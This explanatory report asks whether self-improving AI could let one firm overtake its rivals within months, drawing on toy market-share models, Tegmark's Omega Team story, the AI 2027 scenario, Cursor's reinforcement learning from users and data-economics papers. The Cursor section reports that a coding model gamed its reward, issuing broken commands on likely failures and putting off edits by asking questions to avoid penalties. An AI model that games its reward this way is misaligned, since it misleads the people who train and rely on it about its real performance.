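# Self-improving AI and competition between firms: can one firm's lead erase its rivals' advantages within months?

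## What counts as self-improving AI, and what a competitive advantage is

A self-improving AI is a system whose current use or abilities help improve its later versions, with or without people in the process. Examples include a translation program that improves because its makers retrain it on users' corrections, and a language model that writes part of the software for the model that will replace it. Many kinds of firms now sell or run such systems. A firm that gets ahead seldom ruins its rivals quickly, because they still have customers who find switching a nuisance, experienced staff and perhaps lower costs, which give them time to imitate the leader. If the leader's product kept improving faster than rivals could imitate it, these advantages might stop protecting them, possibly within months.

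Firms have only recently published figures on this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that it added to its own software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" then became popular online, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI had already claimed in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to engineer itself, as quoted in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). By autumn the general press was covering the subject. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that leading laboratories thought autonomous improvement was near, and Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning about self-improving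 AI while working to build it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, states that self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The claim is one sentence in a list of dangers, in a paper about the mathematics of growth. The outcome for firms depends on customers, prices and imitation, which need separate treatment.

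### Three ways a firm's AI gets better

A firm's AI can learn from the firm's own customers through a customer-data loop. For example, users of the translation program correct its sentences, the corrections improve the next version, and the better version attracts more users, who make more corrections. Rivals do not see the corrections, so only the firm's own AI improves from them.

Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorts current systems by the part that changes. ReasoningBank adds entries to a memory, SkillOpt rewrites files that describe skills, HarnessX alters the software around the model and then the model itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own source code. Each needs a way to check whether a change is an improvement, such as a test suite for SkillOpt or a benchmark for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Paying customers can provide such a check for free, which is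 one reason to expect learning from use to work. The part that changes also affects who owns the gain. A firm that rents its model from a supplier can keep a better memory or better instructions to itself, but the supplier normally keeps control of the model's parameters (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour).

An AI can also help to build its successor, which is the AI research loop. Anthropic's 80 per cent is a loose measure of this, because the company warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports that people still choose most of the goals, and that human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August. This is good evidence that researchers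 use the tools heavily, but it does not show how much faster the research goes.

Most firms run neither loop on any significant scale, but their AI still improves when a supplier releases a new model. An insurer whose claims software runs on a rented model can have the improvement within days, and so can every other insurer that rents from the same supplier. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people increasingly to do the work of one of 1,000, but even if that is right, it may not give any company an advantage over another. If all the insurers in a market save the same amount, competition pushes down the price of insurance and policyholders get most of the saving. An insurer gains on the others only by using the new model sooner or better than they do.

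The question therefore differs for developers and users of AI. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models and sell access to them. Users serve customers or run operations with AI, often with a model they rent. For developers, the question is whether the research loop lets one laboratory pull far ahead of the others. For users, it is whether one firm's customer data, or its skill in applying models that every firm can rent, matters more than the upgrades they all receive. The groups overlap, since Anthropic uses its own models heavily and a developer can choose to sell directly to the customers of the firms it supplies.

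### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

The idea of self-improving AI is older than the technology. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, imagined an AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms, and expected a jump in ability that was fast (weeks or hours) and local, meaning that one system would end up far ahead of everything else. The economist Robin Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, disputed that the jump would be local. He argued that minds, like cities, work well because a great many details are right, and that cities improve these details gradually, so none suddenly becomes far better than the rest.

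Since then the phrase has spread well beyond Yudkowsky's case. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describe how usage now varies. Everyone uses it to mean some feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. They place Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in a camp that counts any such feedback. Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's report, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would return to the 2008 meaning, a running AI that changes the algorithm it is running on. By that standard, OpenAI's plan for automated researchers looks like the automation of research rather than recursive self-improvement.

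This confusion makes firms' claims hard to compare. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI). *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning that researchers and models were working together on the next models. Anthropic describes much the same arrangement at its own company. The firms may differ only in vocabulary, though a reader who took both statements at face value would conclude that Google was ahead. Clark's distinction from June covers both cases. In his "maximalist" version, the AI designs its successor alone, while in his "prosaic" version, the laboratories' productivity compounds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists both at the end of a survey that starts with Good.

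Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stopped growing, and call that self-sustaining acceleration. This report uses "self-improving AI" in the broad sense given at the start, with or without people in the process, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for the strong case. The broad sense suits a question about firms because modest feedback that never leads to an explosion could still be enough for a firm to take a rival's customers.

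### What an advantage consists of

A competitive advantage is anything that lets a firm earn more than its rivals in the same market and that those rivals cannot quickly get. Six kinds matter for AI, and a rival's improving AI threatens some more than others.

| Advantage | Example | What a rival's better AI could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | A call centre spends 2 dollars on a query where others spend 3 | Answer the query for a few cents, so that cheap labour stops mattering |
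| Better product | An accounting program makes fewer errors than others | Make fewer errors still |
| Loyal customers | A clinic has used the same booking software for ten years | Become good enough to repay the trouble of moving |
| Data | A lender holds twenty years of repayment records | Manage with fewer records, though it cannot invent the missing ones |
| Distribution | A firm's software already sits on every office computer | Very little directly, since a better product must still reach the buyer |
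| Know-how | An engineering firm's staff know which designs fail | Supply some of that knowledge to anyone who rents the model |

Advantages in cost and know-how look the most exposed to AI, because they often depend on the price and skill of human work, and AI competes directly with that work. Distribution looks the safest, because a firm that owns the channel to the customer can buy a better model and sell it through that channel.

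A lead in AI ability does not determine whether a firm gains market share or profit, though people who speak of a firm "pulling ahead" often treat the three as one. Suppose two firms sell similar software for $100 a month, and one improves its product until customers would pay $110 for it. The effect of that improvement on the firm's share and profit depends on its price and its computing costs. If it charges $110, its customers are no better off than its rival's, so few have a reason to switch. Its market share stays the same, but its profit per customer rises. If it keeps charging $100, it gains customers but earns no more from each than before. If the better product also needs $15 of extra computing power per customer, the firm earns less per customer than before at either price.

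A model that does better on tests may not be a better product. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy, and say the narrow kind could advance rapidly without the broad kind. Ordinary releases can show a milder gap between capability and usefulness. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, Zvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), more intelligent but less useful in many respects, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but market share depends on many such choices, which benchmarks don't measure.

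### Quality gap, time lag, switching cost and elasticity

The quality gap is how much more customers would pay for the leader's product because it is better, as a percentage of the rival's price. If a clinic pays a rival 1,000 dollars a month for booking software and would pay up to 1,150 for the leader's, the quality gap is 15 per cent.

The time lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If it is now December and the clinic's present supplier will match today's rival program in June, the lag is six months. The leader keeps improving in the meantime, so the follower can reach that level on schedule and still be behind. The quality gap produced by a given lag depends on the pace of progress. If a month of progress is worth 1 per cent of the price to customers, a six-month lag means a gap of about 6 per cent. If a month is worth 4 per cent, the gap is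 about 24 per cent. This is the reasoning behind the claim that self-improvement widens the gap to a rival a few months behind. Faster progress can make the follower's product look much worse even if its lag in months stays the same.

A switching cost is the money, effort or data a customer loses by changing supplier. Suppose the clinic would spend 3,000 dollars' worth of staff time moving its records and learning the new program. At a quality gap of 15 per cent, it gains 150 dollars a month by switching if both suppliers charge the same price, so it needs 20 months to recover the cost. If it expects its present supplier to close the gap within six months, it expects to gain at most 900 dollars and does better to stay. So how well switching costs protect a follower depends partly on how soon customers expect it to catch up.

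Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a software firm cuts its price by 1 per cent and sells 3 per cent more, the elasticity of its sales with respect to price is 3 (economists write minus 3, because the two move in opposite directions). The higher the elasticity, the more customers move in response to a given difference between suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues apply elasticities to research in their test for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires that a 1 per cent rise in the level of the technology raise the pace of its improvement by more than 1 per cent. Their rough calculation suggests that AI does not yet meet this condition.

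## Hypothetical cases: a sales assistant, a back-office system and an AI laboratory

One can calculate how quickly a better AI would take a rival's customers, given how fast the leader improves, how fast the rival copies it and how often customers think about leaving. In this example, two fictional online shops, Alder and Birch, sell garden tools at the same prices, and each has 50 per cent of the market. Their numbers are also fictional.

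Alder adds a sales assistant to its website, a chatbot that asks customers about their gardens and recommends tools. Every week Alder retrains it on recommendations that led to sales and those that led to returns. Birch keeps its search box and tries to catch up.

### The sales assistant

Alder's share of the market after a year depends mainly on three inputs.

The speed difference, *a*, is the number of points that Alder adds to the quality gap each month before Birch copies anything. A point is 1 per cent of the price. If Birch had an assistant that improved just as quickly, *a* would be zero, however good both assistants became.

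The copying rate, *c*, is the share of the remaining gap that Birch closes each month. At a copying rate of one sixth, an improvement Alder makes today stays exclusive to it for six months on average.

Customer turnover, *m*, is the share of all Alder and Birch customers who reconsider where to shop in a given month. It excludes a customer who has saved her address and card number at Birch and orders there out of habit, even if Alder has become much better.

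The quality gap after *t* months follows from *a* and *c*:

G(t) = (a/c)(1 − e^(−ct)), or a·t if Birch copies nothing.

Each month Alder adds *a* points to its lead, and Birch closes a fraction *c* of the gap by copying. Birch has more to copy as the gap widens, so the gap grows quickly at first and then levels off at a/c. If *a* is 1 and *c* is one sixth, the gap reaches 5.2 points after a year and never exceeds 6. If *a* is 5 and *c* is unchanged, it levels off at 30 points. If Birch copies nothing, the gap grows without limit.

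Not everyone who reconsiders will choose Alder, since some people prefer Birch's range or live near its depot. Alder wins the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−0.1G)) of them, an S-shaped curve that economists often use for choices between two products. At a gap of zero Alder wins half of these customers, at 10 points 73 per cent, and at 30 points 95 per cent. The 0.1 sets how strongly shoppers react to quality, and it is as invented as everything else. Alder's share of the whole market, S, then changes at the rate

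dS/dt = m(1/(1 + e^(−0.1G)) − S).

In words, a fraction *m* of customers chooses afresh each month and the rest stay where they are. Alder's share rises as long as it wins a larger part of the people choosing than it already has of the market. Starting from 50 per cent, it reaches these levels after twelve months:

| Points gained per month (*a*) | Copying rate (*c*) | Share if 3% reconsider each month | Share if 30% reconsider each month |
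|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one sixth | 53% | 61% |
| 1 | none | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | one sixth | 60% | 89% |
| 5 | none | 62% | 96% |

Customer turnover makes the largest difference. At 3 per cent a month, about 70 per cent of customers never reconsider during the year, and half of those stay with Birch. Alder's share could not exceed 65 per cent even if it won every customer who did reconsider, so improving five times as fast and stopping all copying would together raise it only from 53 to 62 per cent. If turnover were 30 per cent a month, the same two changes would take it to 96 per cent.

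Even then the takeover starts slowly. Alder has 52 per cent after one month, 62 after three and 79 after six, because the gap takes time to open and customers take time to notice it. In the first month, a Birch manager would see almost no change in the sales figures.

Copying has little effect on market share unless customers switch suppliers readily. With 30 per cent turnover and *a* at 5, a copying rate of one sixth reduces Alder's market share by 7 points. If Birch copied six times as fast, so that an improvement stayed exclusive for a month on average, the quality gap could not exceed 5 points and Alder would end the year with about 62 per cent of the market instead of 96. A rival that copies quickly can therefore survive against a fast leader even when customers switch readily.

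The 96 per cent case also requires an unusually good product. A gap that grows by five points a month reaches 60 points after twelve months, so shoppers would pay 160 dollars at Alder for what costs 100 at Birch. That is hard to believe for advice about garden tools, though perhaps less so for software that does a large part of someone's job.

### The back-office system

Suppose Alder had spent its money on operations instead. Its new AI buys stock, plans delivery routes and sets prices, and shoppers never deal with it directly. The speed difference is now in how fast the shops cut costs. Say both shops charge 100 dollars for a typical order that costs them 95 dollars to supply, and the system lowers Alder's cost by 1 dollar a month while Birch copies nothing. After a year, an order costs Alder 83 dollars.

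Customers have no reason to move to Alder unless it passes on some of the saving. If it keeps its price at 100 dollars, its market share stays at 50 per cent and its profit per order rises from 5 dollars to 17. If it passes on half the saving, its price falls gradually to 94 dollars. If a 6-dollar discount attracts customers as much as a 6-point quality gap, Alder ends the year with 52 per cent of the market at 3 per cent turnover and 61 per cent at 30 per cent turnover, earning 11 dollars per order in both cases.

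Alder would earn more by holding its price, at least for the first year. Out of every 100 orders in the market, it would supply 50 and earn 850 dollars. If it passed on half the saving, it would earn about 670 dollars even with the quick-moving customers. A firm with a hidden cost advantage may therefore leave its rival's market share alone for a long time and become much richer. The danger to Birch comes after the tenth month, when Alder's discounted price would be below Birch's cost and Birch could match it only by losing money on every order.

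The back-office system should also be slower to copy directly than the sales assistant. Birch's staff can question the assistant on Alder's website and write down its answers, but they can't do that with a program that plans delivery routes, and for some months they may not even know that Alder has one. Prices are an exception because they are public, so Birch can track and match them without understanding the system that sets them.

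Birch can still get the knowledge in other ways. It can hire one of Alder's planners, buy from the same software company, or rent the model on which Alder built its system. If most of the saving comes from a rented model, the copying rate may be high even if nobody at Birch has seen Alder's software. Alder's advantage lasts longest where it depends on Alder's own records, such as how long its drivers actually take on each street.

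### What the model leaves out

The share formula leaves out prices, but Birch would almost certainly cut its own. In the slowest sales-assistant case, the quality gap never exceeds 6 points, and Birch earns 5 dollars on each 100-dollar order. If Birch gave up that whole profit, it could offset 5 of the 6 points and keep nearly half the market, but it would earn nothing. Alder might also raise its price instead of taking customers. Either response would make market shares move less than the table shows, and Birch can be in serious trouble even when its share looks healthy.

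The formula also sets no limit on how many customers Alder can serve. To go from 50 to 96 per cent of the market, Alder would have to handle nearly twice as many orders, with nearly twice the stock and drivers. If it could expand by only 20 per cent in a year, its share would be at most 60 per cent after that year, however good its assistant was. For a firm that sells access to an AI model, the corresponding limit is computing power.

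The example also leaves out government. A competition authority might well take an interest in a shop with 89 per cent of sales, and a regulator might limit how Alder uses customers' records. The example also doesn't allow a third shop to open, although Alder's growing profits would attract one, and a newcomer with a good rented model might succeed against Alder where Birch failed.

Finally, *a* stays fixed for the whole year. In a customer-data loop, it would rise as Alder gained customers, though it might also fall because the easiest mistakes usually get fixed first. Of the omitted factors, price cuts, capacity limits, regulation and entry would mostly slow the leader down, while a loop that strengthens with use would speed it up.

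### The Omega Team

Two published stories describe a much faster victory than Alder's. The older one is "The Tale of the Omega Team", the prologue to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints it in full. The story is fiction, and Tegmark ends by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen.

The Omegas, a small team inside a large company, build an AI named Prometheus that is designed above all to be good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded the team's expectations. That evening they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn money for small jobs such as transcribing recordings. Each dollar the team spends on cloud computing brings in more than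 two, and because customers pay after about eight hours, the money doubles three times a day.

Income stops growing at about 1 million dollars a day, because the marketplace has a limited number of jobs and the team fears that earning more would attract attention. Even in a story about an AI that improves by the hour, the size of the market limits income almost immediately.

The team then looks for something bigger to sell. Computer games would be very profitable, but they need full access to the player's machine, and a security specialist warns that Prometheus might escape through them. So the Omegas choose animated series. Their website opens a week after the launch with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of a series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Prometheus adds episodes daily. Within a month it has added dozens of new series, and revenue has reached 10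 million dollars a day. After two months the company has overtaken Netflix, and after three it takes in more than 100 million dollars a day, equivalent to roughly 200 million paid episodes.

In terms of the share model, the speed difference is enormous, since the team goes from having no film business to beating Hollywood's best productions within weeks, at almost no cost per episode. Turnover is also close to its maximum, because a viewer signs no contract, risks 49 cents and can keep paying for Netflix. The Omegas can therefore overtake Netflix in revenue without taking any of its subscribers. Alder could never do this to Birch, because each order goes to one shop or the other.

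The story assumes, though, that the copying rate is zero. Nobody else has anything like Prometheus, and nobody outside the team knows it exists. The team invents film producers in remote towns to explain where the series come from, and hires spokespeople to spread the cover story. When Prometheus designs better computer chips, the team uses them only to upgrade Prometheus. If another firm had built a similar system three months later, the Omegas would have faced an equal competitor just as their revenue was passing $100 million a day.

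Change comes more slowly outside entertainment in Tegmark's story. The better hardware takes up to two years to arrive because engineers must learn to build it, and robots replace most workers in manufacturing and transport only over several years. Even with secrecy and a vastly superior AI, takeovers happen within months only where the product is digital and customers can try it for almost nothing.

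### The leading laboratory in *AI 2027*

The second story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025 as its writers' best guess at how AI would develop. Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (Filan, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions but thought many of the details were unlikely. The leading company is a fictional American firm, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The main Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

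OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario gives the speedup as a multiple, where 3 means that OpenBrain's researchers make as much progress on training methods in one week with AI as they would in three weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Research speed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Customers, after rivals match its predecessor |
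| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | OpenBrain only, until China steals it in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | OpenBrain only |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | OpenBrain only, with a cheaper version on sale in July |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | OpenBrain only |

These multiples apply to training methods, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a multiple of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

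In July 2027 the other American companies release models that come close to the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. They are about six months behind, much as they were at the start. But OpenBrain spent those six months working at 3, then 4, then 10 times the normal speed. If each multiple held until the next one in the table, OpenBrain made about 28 months of ordinary progress on training methods in that time.

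In the share model, this means that *a* rises month by month instead of staying constant, because OpenBrain's best product is also its best researcher. The scenario depends mainly on this assumption.

Its second assumption is that American rivals copy little, partly because OpenBrain stops selling its best systems. Outsiders see neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 between January and July 2027. DeepCent does get a copy of Agent-2 when Chinese spies steal its parameters in under two hours, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. The benefit is temporary, as DeepCent has far less computing power, works at about half of OpenBrain's pace and has little hope of stealing a second model. In the model's terms, the copying rate jumps once and then drops back towards zero, after which the gap is more likely to widen than to shrink.

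Customers play a surprisingly small part in this scenario. OpenBrain earns 35 billion dollars in 2026 and spends 40 billion on computing, so it needs investors more than its rivals' customers. When it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, that version outperforms everything else on the market and start-ups rush to build on it. This implies a high *m*, though the scenario never gives OpenBrain's market share. Shortly before that release, the trailing companies ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. By August, officials are drafting plans to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Regulation would probably restrain Alder, but here government intervention could eliminate OpenBrain's competitors.

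Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo have since checked the scenario against events through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI at about 20 billion dollars a year against a predicted 18 billion for the leading company. The estimated effect of AI on research speed was behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

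The latest grading, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, is more favourable to the scenario. The AI Futures Project now estimates that events are moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the leading company would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lose its human programmers than give it up. This is a slightly weaker milestone than the one OpenBrain reaches in March 2027. China's lag appears close to the forecast, at about seven months on a combined index of benchmarks against a predicted six. However, the AI Futures Project saw no sign that the Chinese government had begun to merge the country's AI efforts, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. The group is grading its own forecasts, and several of the measures, especially research speed, are estimates rather than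 counts.

The gap between laboratories matters to a rival as well as their pace. If all the leading laboratories improve together at 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, *a* is close to zero and nobody pulls away. The February grading found that the scenario was clearly wrong about the gap, because the leading American companies were zero to two months apart instead of three to nine. A reader commenting on the grading doubted that any company could be called the leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. If that is right, there is no single quality gap between two laboratories, since each is ahead for some customers and behind for others.

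A close race in early 2026 doesn't refute the scenario, because the sharp acceleration comes in 2027, when a small lead could still become a large one. With research running at ten times its normal speed, as at OpenBrain in June 2027, a rival only one month behind would be missing ten months of ordinary progress on training methods. But the rival would reach the same research speed a month later and then improve as fast as the leader had. Whether it could catch up depends on how long the acceleration lasts and how much it can copy in the meantime.

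## AI products that learn from their customers

Alder's sales assistant improved at a constant pace all year. In a real customer-data loop, the pace depends on how many customers the firm has, how much each one reveals and how much is left to learn. The loop produces a growing lead only if more customers make the product noticeably better and a better product brings in noticeably more customers. Economists have measured both links in web search, and the software company Cursor has published figures on its own loop.

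### The loop at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next change and suggests it, and the developer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of the suggestions that developers accepted or ignored. Jain writes for Cursor, so the figure is self-reported.

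Cursor turns each record into a number called a reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a developer accepts with probability *p*, showing a suggestion scores an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. So a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

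Cursor then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common, a method called reinforcement learning. The mathematics works only if the scores come from the version that Cursor is adjusting, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can start the next adjustment. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If developers typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. The improvement came mainly from holding back poor suggestions.

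Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, company post, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version on a set of tasks and releases it if the results show no serious decline.

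Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version of Composer 1.5 and others the old one over the same period. With the new version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. The post does not give the number of cycles behind these gains, so a firm that releases a new version every five hours may still be improving slowly. None of the three measures shows how much more a customer would pay, which is needed to calculate the quality gap.

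### Where the loop breaks

A developer may reject a good suggestion because the phone rang, so a single reaction is weak evidence of a suggestion's quality. Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress. This favours firms with many users. A rival with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would need about six weeks to collect the data Cursor collects in an hour.

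Old records of user reactions give Cursor less of an advantage, because this kind of training needs reactions to the current version of the model. The model keeps what it learned from earlier reactions, but further progress depends on how many people use the product now. A rival that quickly won many users could learn at a similar pace without Cursor's archive.

The reward can also be wrong. At first, Cursor threw out cases in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The number of edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. More customers would not have solved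 either problem, since they would only have added more of the same misleading signal.

Privacy rules and contracts can prevent a company from using one customer's data to improve its product for others. Suppose a hospital lets a transcription company learn from its doctors' corrections but forbids it to pool the recordings with those of other hospitals. The company can still improve the service for that hospital, but the next hospital to sign up doesn't benefit from those improvements. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that privacy restrictions, like compulsory data sharing, can unintentionally leave customers worse off overall.

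Rivals may also find the data elsewhere. Hagiu and Wright say that public datasets and better AI removed most of the value of customers' data in speech recognition. Coding firms can simulate much of what they need, because a simulated computer behaves much like a real one. Jackson and colleagues say that users are much harder to simulate, so the part of Cursor's data that rivals can't get is probably how people react to the code.

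The training method is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar system, which records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. A competitor could build the same kind of system from this documentation, but it would still need users to learn from.

### Hagiu and Wright's model

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright worked out when a lead in customer data lasts. Their 2023 paper, *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguishes two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers, as Google Maps does when it uses every driver's speed to predict traffic. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one person, as a smart thermostat does to its owner's habits.

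The working-paper version, Hagiu and Wright (2020), which has the same title, starts with across-user learning. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price, period after period, and each customer buys from one of them in each period. Customers value a firm's product at *s* + *f*(*N*). Here *s* is the product's value without any customer data, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market, and *f* is the learning curve, which shows how much value that experience adds. The winner is the firm with the higher

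V = s + (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …].

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much firms and customers care about the future. V is therefore an average of the product's value over all later periods that gives nearer periods more weight, assuming the firm wins every time. Future value matters today because a firm that expects large profits later will accept a loss now to get the customers. The entrant wins if its V is at least as high as the incumbent's.

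Suppose each year of customer data adds 20 dollars to what people would pay for a translation program, up to five years of data. The incumbent has four years of data and the entrant has none, so the incumbent's data make its program worth 80 dollars more today. If δ is 0.9, the learning part of V is 98 dollars for the incumbent and about 74 for the entrant. The entrant can win the market if its program is worth about 24 dollars more for some other reason, such as a better underlying model. If learning continued for 20 years instead of five, the entrant would need an advantage of about 69 dollars, even though its lack of data would still put it 80 dollars behind today.

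If learning stops early, the incumbent's lead is worth less because the entrant soon reaches the same ceiling on product quality. The entrant can sell cheaply until then and recover the money afterwards. If the entrant's ceiling is higher, it can win even with less data than the incumbent, provided that firms and customers care enough about the future.

Many learning curves are S-shaped: the first data add almost nothing, then value rises quickly, then it levels off. Until a firm reaches the rise, how much more data it needs matters more than how much it has. An entrant that needs few examples to start learning can therefore be better placed than an incumbent that has more data but is further from the rise. Hagiu and Wright find that a new technique that lets both firms manage with less data strengthens the incumbent if neither firm has reached the rising part of the curve, because the incumbent's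 advantage arrives sooner. If both are already on the rising part, the technique weakens the incumbent, because learning ends sooner for both.

In their model, the winning firm keeps most of the benefit. As its product improves, it raises its price until customers are only just willing to stay, so they end up with no more than the losing firm would have offered them. The authors expect customers to get a share of the gains under less extreme kinds of competition.

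The model predicts who wins but is little help in estimating how long it takes. In each period, every customer chooses again and takes the better deal, so the whole market moves at once. This is equivalent to customer turnover of 100 per cent in the Alder and Birch example. An entrant with the higher V could still need years to win a market in which few customers ever reconsider.

Under within-user learning, the condition for winning is the same, but the winner earns less. The product fits each customer better over time, so customers lose more by leaving. Hagiu and Wright assume that customers foresee this and expect to have less bargaining power later, so the firm has to offer them a lower price at the start. Firms can also create switching costs on purpose, which raises separate questions about how quickly customers switch.

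### When learning creates a network effect

A product has a network effect if it is worth more to each user because other people use it, as a telephone is. Learning from customers resembles this, but Hagiu and Wright show that it often lacks an important feature of network effects, which is that customers must guess what other people will choose.

With across-user learning, earlier customers have made the product better, but if switching is free, a new customer does not need to predict what others will do. She can compare two translation programs as they are today, pick the better deal, and switch if the other improves next year. If products learn only within users, other people's choices do not affect her product at all.

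Customers' expectations about how many others will choose a product matter in three cases. First, a cloud product may improve during a customer's subscription, so its value to her depends on how many others sign up now. Second, a customer who pays once for a product and keeps it for years cares about all the later buyers whose data will improve it. Third, a search engine may both adapt to each user and improve with everyone's searches. A user will then not want to start again elsewhere, so he prefers the engine he expects others to choose, even if the engines are free. Hagiu and Wright think this probably gives Google a genuine network effect.

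Suppose the translation program in the five-year example also improves during the year for which customers pay. Customers' expectations about each other can then decide which firm wins. The entrant needs an advantage of about 18 dollars if customers settle on whichever program would be best for them as a group, but about 26 dollars if they expect everyone else to stay with the incumbent whenever that is a plausible outcome. The entrant's program is equally good in both cases, but in the second each customer judges it as if it will be a year of learning behind.

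Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in. In their model, the advantage from data disappears once both firms reach the same ceiling. An ordinary network may keep gaining value as people join. But data from customers who leave can keep improving the product, while a telephone network immediately loses the value those customers added.

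### More data in web search

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches, and a central question for competition authorities has been whether its data keep it there. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied both links of the loop in the United States. They used logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing to test whether more data improve quality, and ran a field experiment to test whether better quality attracts customers.

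The researchers sampled 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year. They tracked how often users clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated, and counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. This excludes other causes, such as a news story going stale. The gains below were calculated for this report from the published parameters of their fitted curve.

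| Earlier searches for the same term | Gain in click rate since the first search | Gain per extra search since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.017 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.0020 points |
| 10,000 | 6.7 points | 0.0002 points |

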